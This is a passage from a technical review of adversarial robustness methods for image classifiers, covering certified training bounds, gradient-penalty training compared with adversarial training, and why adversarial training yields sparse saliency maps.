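The earlier example, 4·max(h₁, 0) − max(h₂, 0), has a true maximum of 4 when the perturbation set is an ℓ1 ball of radius 2. The second unit is on at x, so RUB replaces its term with −h₂ and evaluates 4·max(h₁, 0) − h₂ at the ball's four corners. This gives a bound of 5, attained at (0, 2). Setting t to 0 for the second unit would give exactly 4, and Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes give 4.75.

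On MNIST with a small fully connected network, aRUB training reached 96.95% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.1, compared with 96.99% for PGD training. At radius 0.3, the accuracies were 89.96% and 93.16%. aRUB training processed about 15 times as many batches per second as PGD training. RUB was only slightly faster than PGD on images because it evaluates 1,568 corners for each MNIST digit.

The paper also reports that RUB is much more robust than other methods at large radii, but some of its accuracy figures are too high to be worst-case values. On Fashion-MNIST, the RUB network kept 37.77% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 5. A radius that large covers the whole range of pixel values, so an adversary can turn any image into any other. The best a classifier can do against that adversary is to always give the same answer, which is right 10% of the time with ten equally common classes. The attacks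 must therefore have missed the worst perturbations. This doesn't affect RUB's ℓ1 certificates, which are computed without running an attack.

### Making the training problem convex

These objectives are still non-convex in the weights. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) removes this difficulty for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. It builds on Pilanci and Ergen's result that ordinary training of a wide enough network of this kind, with a squared penalty on the weights, has the same optimal value as a convex problem. The convex problem lists every on/off pattern a hidden unit can have across the training examples. For each pattern i, it has one weight vector, vᵢ, for units with positive output weights and another, wᵢ, for units with negative output weights. Linear constraints force both vectors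 to produce pattern i.

Bai and colleagues require the pattern to hold for every perturbation as well. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means

|⟨vᵢ, xₖ⟩| ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁, with the sign that the pattern requires, for every training input xₖ

and the same for wᵢ. This is the earlier condition for a unit not to switch inside the ball. The network is then linear on the ball around each training example, and the worst hinge loss has the exact form

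max(1 − yₖ⟨rₖ, xₖ⟩ + ε‖rₖ‖₁, 0)

where rₖ is the sum of vᵢ − wᵢ over the patterns that are on for example k. The whole problem is convex, so a solver can find its global minimum.

That minimum is an upper bound on the best achievable adversarial loss. For any network that satisfies the constraints, the formula gives the exact worst case on the training data. Unlike the triangle's gap, the gap here arises because the constraints exclude networks whose units switch inside a ball, and one of those might achieve a lower loss.

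The number of patterns can grow exponentially with the rank of the data, which is up to 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so Bai and colleagues sample them at random. For ordinary training, they prove that after sampling at least (n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1 patterns for n examples, the chance that one more random pattern would lower the training loss is at most ψ, with confidence 1 − ξ. With 1,000 examples and ψ = ξ = 0.1, that is 100,099 patterns. The theorem doesn't limit how far the loss is from its minimum, because a rare pattern could still lower it a lot. Bai and colleagues report better robustness than with FGSM and PGD training, but their method covers only binary classification and regression with shallow networks.

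### Why looser bounds can train better

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training on the tightest available bound often fails, even though a tighter bound certifies more examples on a fixed network. They trained the same MNIST network with different relaxations and measured the share of test digits each could certify at radius 0.3. The tightness score measures how much each relaxation certifies on an ordinarily trained network, over a range of radii.

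| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for uncertain units only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) (intervals, then CROWN for the last layer) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN (the triangle's long edge and an adaptive lower line) | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Gradient descent must have failed to find the best weights for hBox. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, its best weights certify at least as many examples. hBox is strictly tighter than interval bounds, yet it did worse.

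They point to two properties that make the search harder, discontinuity and sensitivity. CROWN bounds an uncertain ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 if |l| ≥ u and slope 1 otherwise, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the training loss jump. The gradient does not reflect this jump. A loss is sensitive if it responds strongly non-linearly to changes in the weights. Interval bounds are continuous and insensitive. The explanation fits the table, but it is hard to test in isolation because modifying a relaxation to improve one property often made another worse.

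### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The leading methods for ℓ∞ perturbations now combine attacks with interval bounds. One of them, CC-IBP, computes each rival's lead twice, once at the input an attack found and once as an interval bound. It trains on a weighted average of the two, with weight 1 − α on the attack's value and α on the bound. In the two-unit example, where a successful attack gives −1 and the interval bound is 1, α = 0.25 gives −0.5. For α strictly between 0 and 1, the training loss isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true worst case, so the network has to be certified after training.

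Branch and bound can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into one case where an uncertain unit is on and one where it is off, then bounding each separately. In the example, one split is enough. If the second unit is on, its output is exactly h₂ and the triangle bound for f becomes 2δ₁ − 3, which is at most −1. If it is off, the bound is at most −2. The larger value, −1, is the true worst case. However, the number of splits can grow exponentially with network size. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) ran its verification for every dataset except MNIST on a cluster whose nodes each have four H100 GPUs.

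Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack at the same radius, since a certificate rules out every successful attack within that radius. A network's true robust accuracy lies between the two. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both, using AutoAttack for the attacks. This research is still small in scale, and the paper's tests use a seven-layer convolutional network with radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 1/255 on TinyImageNet.

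*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes a trade-off that more than eight years of work on certified training have not removed. Adversarially trained networks are more accurate on clean images and resist attacks better than certifiable ones, but verifiers can't certify them in a reasonable time. De Palma trains a certifiable network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. This improved the balance between clean and certified accuracy, and the trained networks had far higher certified accuracy than the networks they imitated.

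## Do networks trained with a gradient penalty resist attack?

A gradient penalty provides no certificate of robustness, so the main evidence that a network trained with one is robust comes from attacking it. Early results were weak or poorly tested, and the best later ones depend on the architecture. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a vision transformer on clean ImageNet images with the ℓ1 penalty. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255 was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for three-step adversarial training. Training a ReLU network with the same penalty failed, and its accuracy under attack was 6.82%.

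### Differentiating a gradient

Training with the penalty requires differentiating g with respect to the weights θ, which involves second derivatives. The usual method is double backpropagation, which has three steps.

1. Run the input through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the input to get g, recording every operation on the way.
3. Add the penalty to the loss and backpropagate from the total to the weights, through the operations of both earlier steps.

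Drucker and Le Cun (1992) reasoned in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* that a small change in the input should not change the output. They were not considering an attacker.

The second derivatives only matter here as the rate at which an ordinary gradient changes. For the ℓ1 penalty, let s = sign(g), so that ‖g‖₁ = ⟨s, g⟩. If no entry of g is zero,

∇θ‖g‖₁ = limit, as h → 0, of (∇θℓ(x + hs) − ∇θℓ(x))/h

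A small but finite h therefore gives an approximation that needs only ordinary gradients. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) used this idea for squared norms. Its algorithm for the squared ℓ2 norm processes each batch as follows.

1. Compute g for each example and scale it to length 1, giving u = g/‖g‖₂ (or u = 0 if g is zero).
2. Treat u as a constant and form a second input, z = x + hu.
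3. Average ℓ(x) + λ·((ℓ(z) − ℓ(x))/h)² over the batch.
4. Update the weights by ordinary backpropagation on this average.

The quotient approximates the slope of the loss along u, which is ‖g‖₂. For ℓ∞ attacks, the method uses u = sign(g)/√d, where d is the number of input entries. The squared quotient is then about ‖g‖₁²/d, so with the same λ the penalty is d times weaker than a penalty on ‖g‖₁².

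FGSM training belongs to the same family. Setting h = ε in the finite-difference formula for ∇θ‖g‖₁, multiplying by ε and adding ∇θℓ(x) gives ∇θℓ(x + εs), the FGSM update. Double backpropagation corresponds to the limit h → 0, finite differences use a small h, and FGSM uses h = ε.

Finlay and Oberman expected their method to discourage curvature too, because the quotient reflects any curvature in the loss between x and z. But they used h = 0.01, which on CIFAR-10 puts z about 170 times closer to x than an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 would (if pixel values run from 0 to 1). The quotient therefore reveals little about the loss near the edge of the ball.

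They found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10. They considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it on Swin-B, the base-size Swin Transformer.

| Measure of cost | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and Oberman, CIFAR-10, total hours | 2.06 | 5.15 (finite differences) | 12.10 (7 steps) |
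| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, Swin-B, network passes per batch | 2 | 5 (double backpropagation) | 8 (3 steps) |
| The same, seconds per batch | 0.749 | 1.848 | 2.943 |

In both experiments the penalty made training about 2.5 times as long. The saving relative to adversarial training depends mostly on the number of attack steps. It is 37% when adversarial training uses three steps, but FGSM training needs only four passes and so takes less computation than the penalty.

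### Early results and doubtful attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that penalised networks resisted transferred adversarial examples, which are inputs perturbed to fool a different network. This test is lenient because the attacker does not use the gradients of the network under attack. The penalised Swin-B later had 63.59% accuracy against PGD examples transferred from an adversarially trained network, compared with 54% when PGD used the Swin-B's own gradients and 51.58% under AutoAttack.

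In the thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), Ross also claimed robustness "comparable or better than adversarial training" against white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients.

A later test of the same kind of penalty gave a much less favorable result. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identified three reasons why an attack can fail on a network that isn't robust:

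- The loss is so close to zero that rounding errors swamp its gradient. Aiming the attack at the second most likely class avoids this.
- ReLUs switch on or off as the input moves, which makes the gradient at the starting point misleading. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function when computing the attack's gradient helps.
- The attack takes too few steps. Starting it along a direction of high curvature makes better use of the steps it has.

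Gradient masking is a particular concern for gradient penalties because the loss's input gradient shrinks as the network grows confident in the correct class. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. At a logit margin of 20, 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A network could therefore reduce the penalty by becoming overconfident.

Lee and Chandrakasan tested a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty. Its accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 12.80% with the standard attack and 12.79% with the improved one. A network with spectral normalisation, which limits the size of each layer's weight matrix, fell from 7.50% to 2.25%. The penalty's robustness was therefore genuine, but it was small compared with that of adversarial training, which reached 64.82% under the improved attack. The penalised network kept more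 clean accuracy, 89.75% against 82.67% for adversarial training, so a stronger penalty might have done better under attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient penalties closely match adversarial training at a very small radius. They also found that, as networks were trained with PGD, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. The same problem could limit gradient penalties, because they also act only on training images.

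Finlay and Oberman tested more carefully. They ran four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, on 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each. All their networks used ReLUs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% |
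| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% |

They call the penalty competitive and say it falls about 5 points short. That is fair at 2/255, where the penalized network trails the best one by 1.7 points, but at 8/255 it trails by 12.7. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with a squared ℓ2 penalty. Under ℓ∞ attack, the correct class was among its top five answers for 47% of images at 2/255 and 4% at 8/255. They lacked the resources to train a network adversarially for comparison.

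### A transformer trained on clean images

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a Swin-B that had already learned ImageNet in the ordinary way and trained it for another 100 epochs on

0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·ε‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255

They divide ε by 0.225 because the network receives rescaled pixel values. In ordinary pixel units the two factors cancel. The network was trained without adversarial examples. The adversarially trained network started from the same weights and trained for the same number of epochs.

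| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three steps at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap under AutoAttack is 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. The researchers acknowledge that adversarial training at a smaller radius might have widened the first two gaps. At larger radii, they measured accuracy with 100-step PGD instead, and the gap grew but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255.

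The penalty also did better than one-step adversarial training. A network with the same architecture, trained using FGSM with a random start, suffered catastrophic overfitting after epoch 43. By epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Just before the collapse it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network, which did not collapse in 100 epochs.

Some earlier penalties only hid the gradient, so the attacks matter as much as the training. AutoAttack includes targeted attacks, which deal with the near-zero loss that Lee and Chandrakasan describe, and Square, a search that uses no gradients. Doubling the steps of the gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by 0.02 points, and adding the further attacks from AutoAttack's extended version raised it by 0.08. These results are good evidence against simple masking. However, the team that trained the network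 ran all the checks and used general-purpose attacks. An attack designed for penalised networks would be a harder test.

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 gave a similar gap. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with the penalty kept 39.60% accuracy and an adversarially trained one kept 42.05%. Their clean accuracies were 77.74% and 69.81%, respectively. The 2.45-point gap probably understates the penalty's disadvantage because the adversarial baseline is weak. Mehouachi and Jabari's one-step method reached 49.62% under AutoAttack on the same dataset.

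### A heavier penalty than the theory prescribes

Dividing the Swin-B objective by 0.8 gives ℓ(x) + 1.5·ε‖g‖₁, so the penalty is 1.5 times as large as in the first-order theory. To first order, the network was therefore trained against attacks of radius 6/255 and tested against attacks of radius 4/255.

They also varied the balance, weighting the loss by 2 − w and the penalty by w, and fine-tuned the first network for 30 epochs at each setting. Accuracy under attack was highest at w = 1.4, at 52.48%, while clean accuracy fell to 76.28%. At this setting the penalty is 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3, times the first-order value, which corresponds to a radius of 9.3/255.

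The extra weight makes sense if the tangent underestimates the true rise in loss, as in the earlier logistic example, where a factor of about 1.56 would have corrected it. On Swin-B, both the loss and the gradient norm increased substantially along the path from a clean image to an attacked one, so the slope at the clean image underestimated the rise in loss. But the right factor varies between examples, and a single weight can only correct the average.

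The 51.58% result is evidence that a penalty on the input gradient can produce robustness when the penalty's strength is tuned. It is weaker evidence that ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ is a good estimate of the worst-case loss at radius ε.

### Why did the ReLU network fail?

Swin transformers use GeLU, an activation function that resembles the ReLU but bends smoothly around zero. To test how much this smoothness matters, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pre-trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or with SiLU, t/(1 + e^(−t)), which is also smooth. The replacement reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned each network for three epochs, including the one with ReLUs. They then trained copies for 50 epochs with each method. They weighted the loss and the penalty equally, so the penalty had exactly its first-order strength.

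| Training | Activation | Clean | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial, three steps | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial, three steps | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial, three steps | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points for networks trained with the gradient penalty and by 1 point for those trained adversarially. With smooth activations, the penalty came within 3 points of adversarial training, even without the extra weight.

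There are two possible explanations. The tangent might be a poor approximation because of the kinks in the loss, or the penalised objective might be sound but too hard to minimise.

The clean accuracy points to the second. If the approximation were the main problem, training would succeed on its own terms. The network would classify clean images well, have small gradients at those images, and then fail under attack. Instead it could no longer classify clean images. The attack spared 40% of the images it got right, not far below the 50% for the GeLU network. (The comparison flatters the ReLU network somewhat, because a poor classifier probably gets mostly easy images right.)

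A single hidden unit shows what might go wrong. Let the score be f = v·σ(wx + b), where σ is the activation function. Its gradient with respect to the input is vw·σ′(wx + b), and the derivative of that gradient with respect to the bias b is

vw·σ″(wx + b)

For a ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Lowering b far enough would switch the unit off and remove its contribution to the gradient entirely, but double backpropagation gives no hint of this. It can only suggest shrinking v or w, which also weakens the signal the classifier relies on. With a smooth activation, σ″ is positive around zero, and b gets a useful signal. (When the penalty is on the cross-entropy, the factor 1 − p also depends on b, so a ReLU network isn't entirely without one.)

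Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give a more general version of this explanation. The gradient of a ReLU network isn't differentiable, so gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reduce a penalty on that gradient. They found that accuracy also crashed on smooth networks when the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser didn't adapt its step sizes.

Other ReLU networks have trained successfully with a penalty, so the failure isn't universal. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small networks this way, and Finlay and Oberman trained a 34-layer one. But Finlay and Oberman's squared penalty was weak where gradients were small. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 1, it was about ‖g‖₁²/3,072, which is less than (8/255)‖g‖₁ whenever ‖g‖₁ is below 96. The ReLU problem may therefore appear only when the penalty is strong enough to compete with adversarial training.

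Starting penalised training from the weights of an adversarially trained ReLU network would help to separate the two explanations. Such networks combine reasonable accuracy with small gradients. For a public ResNet-50 of this kind, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient was 57, compared with 3,013 for an ordinary one. If the network stayed accurate under the penalty, the difficulty would lie in reaching such weights through penalised training alone. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't report such a run.

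It is also unclear how smooth the activation should be. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the largest value of σ″ in three families of smooth activations. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when this value was between 4 and 10. They attribute the fall at higher values to a more sharply curved loss as a function of the weights. The largest value is about 0.8 for GeLU and 0.5 for SiLU, so an activation closer to a ReLU than either might work better. But Yu and colleagues used only adversarial training, with one run per setting. With a gradient penalty, σ″ also enters the training signal directly, so the best range could be quite different.

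### What adversarial training does differently

At the clean images, the two robust Swin-B networks have similar gradient norms and curvature. The ℓ2 norm of the gradient averages 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. The largest curvature averages 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one, compared with roughly a million for the ordinary network. So penalising the gradient also removed nearly all the curvature at those points, although the objective has no curvature term.

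The networks differ away from the clean images. Along the direction of attack, the gradient norm and the curvature rise faster in the penalised network. The adversarially trained network has a higher loss very close to the clean image and a lower loss further out. Its loss is also closer to linear across the ball, with an average error of 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ against 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ on Abad Rocamora and colleagues' random test of linearity. One would expect this from a method that trains at the edge of the ball, and it could account for much of the 4.5-point gap. It also fits with the gap growing as the radius increases.

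Applying the penalty at other points changed the results only slightly. Ten epochs of fine-tuning with the penalty on images with random noise raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty on PGD examples raised its robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%.

The two methods also differ on misclassified images. After adversarial training, the network has large gradients on most misclassified clean images, while the penalised network has small gradients on many of them. A small gradient doesn't improve robust accuracy when the answer is already wrong, so the penalty may be partly reducing gradients where that can't help.

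The ℓ1 penalty should favor sparse gradients, yet over 1,000 validation images, the adversarially trained network had more near-zero gradient entries than the penalised one, even though its average entry was slightly larger. Nearly all the difference came from the green color channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues speculate that this is related to the special role of green in digital cameras, but they couldn't test the idea. Doubling the penalty on green lowered both clean and robust accuracy by about 0.3 points.

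This doesn't refute the derivation. To first order, adversarial training minimises the same ℓ1 norm, and both methods adjust weights that affect the gradients of many pixels at once, so neither can freely set single entries to zero. The extra entries also have practically no effect on the loss under attack, because they are between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹, while the average entry in a public adversarially trained Swin-B is around 10⁻⁴. But the result does show that an ℓ1 penalty on a deep network need not give a sparser gradient than adversarial training.

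Networks can also gain some robustness from clean images without a penalty on the gradient's size. In both robust networks, the gradient is largest along the edges in the image, while in the ordinary network it is largest in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore trained a Swin-B to align the gradient of a class score with a map of the image's edges, using cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's size. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.80% on clean images.

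They take this as evidence that gradients resembling the image cause robustness, but their own failed attempt shows that resemblance alone isn't enough. When they aligned the absolute value of the gradient with the edges, the maps resembled the images, but the gradient flipped sign rapidly between neighboring pixels and the network wasn't robust.

### Standing against other methods

On ImageNet, the penalised Swin-B was about 8 points behind the strongest network in the 2024 comparison, a larger Swin transformer with 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. That network came from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and was trained adversarially, like the other robust public models in the comparison.

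Adversarial training was still the usual standard in 2026. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, from August of that year, describes it as the defense that has consistently withstood attacks designed to break it, and treats gradient penalties as one of several substitutes that need less computation.

The paper's own substitute does not use input gradients. For a given input, a ReLU layer has the same effect as subtracting from the layer's values their component along a particular direction, which can be found from the forward pass. Tracing these directions back to the input gives one sensitive direction per hidden layer, and training penalises the network's response along them. On MNIST, removing the sensitive directions from perturbations cut an attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas removing the same number of random directions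 cut it only to 25.42%.

The method takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. It matched three-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's ℓ2 length and forty-step adversarial training up to 1.2%, but did worse than each beyond those limits. Since it needs no second derivatives, it avoids the difficulty that double backpropagation has with ReLUs. But like the gradient penalty, it relies on the network's behavior close to the clean input, and it was tested on much smaller images than those Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used.

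## What does the penalty do to saliency maps?

A gradient penalty shrinks the gradient of the loss, whereas a saliency map shows the gradient of a class score. For cross-entropy, the loss gradient is g = −∇p/p, where p is the probability of the correct class, but Gong and colleagues multiply ∇p by p instead of dividing by it. The correct ℓ1 penalty is therefore larger than theirs by a factor of 1/p², which is 1.02 at p = 0.99 and 100 at p = 0.1.

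The mistake changes which examples the penalty seems to act on. With two classes, ∇p = p(1 − p)∇m, where m is the margin, so the correct penalty is ε(1 − p)‖∇m‖₁, while their formula gives εp²(1 − p)‖∇m‖₁. At p = 0.1, the coefficients of ε‖∇m‖₁ are 0.9 and 0.009, respectively. The correct penalty gives the most weight to the examples that the network fits worst, and less as the network becomes confident. Their formula suggests instead that training nearly ignores the worst-fit examples. Their experiments are unaffected because they compute each perturbation from the gradient of the loss itself.

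The factor also has no effect on how sparse a map of p is, since g and ∇p have zeros in the same places. A map of a raw score s is different. With several classes,

g = Σ pₖ(∇sₖ − ∇s_y)

where y is the correct class. Adding the same function of the input to every score leaves the probabilities, the loss and g unchanged, but it adds that function's gradient to every score's map. So a network can have a sparse loss gradient and a dense score map. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, avoid this problem by taking maps from log-probabilities. For the correct class, their map is g itself.

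### Why linear models become sparse

In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the weight vector w at every input, so a sparse map means sparse weights. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied how ℓ∞ adversarial training changes these weights. They shift each feature so that its averages in the two classes are opposite, and define its strength aᵢ as the average of yxᵢ. If feature i is independent of the others given the label, and the loss is convex and decreasing in the margin, one step of gradient descent changes |wᵢ| on average by at most a multiple of

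c·(sign(wᵢ)·aᵢ − ε)

where c is the average steepness of the loss under attack. With ε = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.03 loses weight at a rate of at least 0.07c. The bound becomes exact for very small weights, so in ordinary training, where ε = 0, a small weight of the right sign would grow.

The theorem covers a single step, but the same calculation applies at the end of training. If wᵢ is zero, increasing |wᵢ| adds εc per unit to the loss, because it gives the adversary more to exploit, and subtracts at most c|aᵢ| per unit. Zero is therefore the best weight whenever |aᵢ| ≤ ε. Ordinary training sets the weight to zero only if aᵢ = 0.

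Chalasani and colleagues mostly use integrated gradients, a variant of the saliency map. This method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline u, such as a black image, to the input x, and multiplies each entry by xᵢ − uᵢ. For a linear classifier, the result is proportional to (xᵢ − uᵢ)wᵢ, so it is zero wherever wᵢ is zero.

They also prove that, for these models, the worst-case loss exactly equals the clean loss plus the largest ℓ1 norm, over allowed perturbations δ, of the integrated gradients of the loss between x and x + δ. For a deep network, this expression is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because integrated gradients add up to the change in the loss, and the sum of their absolute values can't be smaller than that change.

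They measure sparsity with the Gini index of the absolute values in the map. The index is 0 if all the values are equal and close to 1 if only one is nonzero. If a fraction q of the values are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero, the index is 1 − q. Gaussian noise has a Gini index of 0.41, so a moderate value doesn't mean a map has any structure. The table gives the gain in the index over ordinary training for maps computed with integrated gradients.

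| Dataset | Model | Adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep network | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom (tabular) | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase (tabular) | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 |

In logistic regression the gradient is proportional to the weights, so penalising the weights has almost the same effect as adversarial training. In a deep network, each entry of the gradient combines weights from every layer, so making the weights sparse does little to make the saliency map sparse. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by between 0.57 and 4.7 points on these datasets.

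### A limit theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For n training examples, they minimise

average loss + ε·TV_ε(f) + (λ/2)·Σ(aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖₂²)

where f is the network's output and TV_ε is the nonlocal total variation, which measures how far an adversary can push f in the harmful direction. The last term is weight decay, with wⱼ and aⱼ the input and output weights of hidden unit j. The theorem makes these assumptions:

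- There are two classes and the inputs fill a bounded region. Each class has a continuous density, and the total density is positive everywhere.
- The loss can't change faster than a constant times the change in f, and large outputs of the same sign on every input are clearly worse than optimal.
- Some function with a finite Barron semi-norm achieves the lowest possible average loss. The Barron semi-norm of f is the least weight decay needed to represent f, allowing infinitely many hidden units.
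- As n grows, ε shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that (ln n)^1.5/(ε√n) also vanishes. The number of hidden units grows faster than 1/ε².
- The ratio λ/ε approaches a positive, finite number α, so the weight decay shrinks at the same rate as ε.

Then some subsequence of the trained networks converges, with probability 1. Among all functions with the lowest average loss, the limit minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖∗ + α·(Barron semi-norm of f)

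For ℓ∞ perturbations the dual norm is ℓ1. If f is linear, the expression is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which favors sparse weights.

The theorem explains less about sparsity in practice than this suggests, because the gradient term affects the limit only when several functions tie for the lowest loss. Cross-entropy satisfies the assumptions, but it is strictly convex in f, so only one function achieves the lowest average loss. Training with weight decay alone would approach the same function if the decay shrank slowly enough. The limit therefore can't explain why adversarial training with cross-entropy gives sparser maps. With absolute error, ties occur only where the two labels are equally likely.

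Even where there is a tie, the ℓ1 norm isn't always lower for sparse gradients. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a plane and f jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary. The gradient term is proportional to the horizontal distance the boundary covers plus the vertical distance. This sum is 1 for a vertical line across a unit square and 1.6 for a line that drifts sideways by 0.6 on the way, so the penalty is lower for the vertical line. But between two fixed points, the sum is the same for a diagonal and a staircase.

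Lunk and colleagues' two-dimensional example is of this kind. The labels are equally likely inside a square, and the data outside it force the boundary to join two opposite corners. The trained boundary had long axis-parallel stretches with ℓ∞ perturbations and was roughly diagonal with ℓ2 perturbations. The ℓ2 penalty explains the diagonal because it is the shortest path between the corners. The ℓ1 penalty allows axis-parallel stretches but doesn't require them, so something else in the training must have produced them.

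The conditions on n are also demanding. Lunk and colleagues suggest ε = n^(−1/3) as one choice that satisfies them. With this choice, (ln n)^1.5/(ε√n) is about 5.9 for 50,000 examples and falls below 0.1 only with more than 10²¹. The true requirement may be much milder, since the theorem only shows that these rates are sufficient. The assumption of positive density is doubtful for images, which probably occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

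Lunk and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their objective coincides with adversarial training for the zero–one loss, but is a variant of adversarial training for cross-entropy. The proof requires weight decay as strong as the adversarial term and doesn't cover deeper networks or more than two classes. They expect the proof to extend to several classes and deep residual networks.

### Smaller gradients and sparser gradients

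Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds for each of several values of ε, keeping weight decay fixed. They also tested public ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. On both datasets, adversarial training lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient and increased the share of entries below fixed thresholds. On CIFAR-10, this happened even at small values of ε that barely affected clean accuracy.

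Counting entries below a threshold is weak evidence of sparsity, because halving the whole gradient also pushes more entries below it. Lunk and colleagues therefore also report the Hoyer index,

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)/(√d − 1)

which doesn't change when the gradient is rescaled. It is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. This is another way of expressing Mehouachi and Jabari's participation ratio. The index rose with ε on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

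The control experiments on CIFAR-10 are the best evidence that the ℓ∞ adversary causes the effect. Stronger weight decay barely changed the Hoyer index. Adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations changed the gradient's ℓ1 norm, but the Hoyer index stayed about the same or fell slightly. So ℓ2 training changes the size of the gradient without concentrating it on fewer pixels, as the duality predicts.

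This result is hard to reconcile with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient stayed almost exactly proportional, whichever one they penalised. Proportional norms would leave the Hoyer index unchanged. They used small convolutional networks, which may explain the difference.

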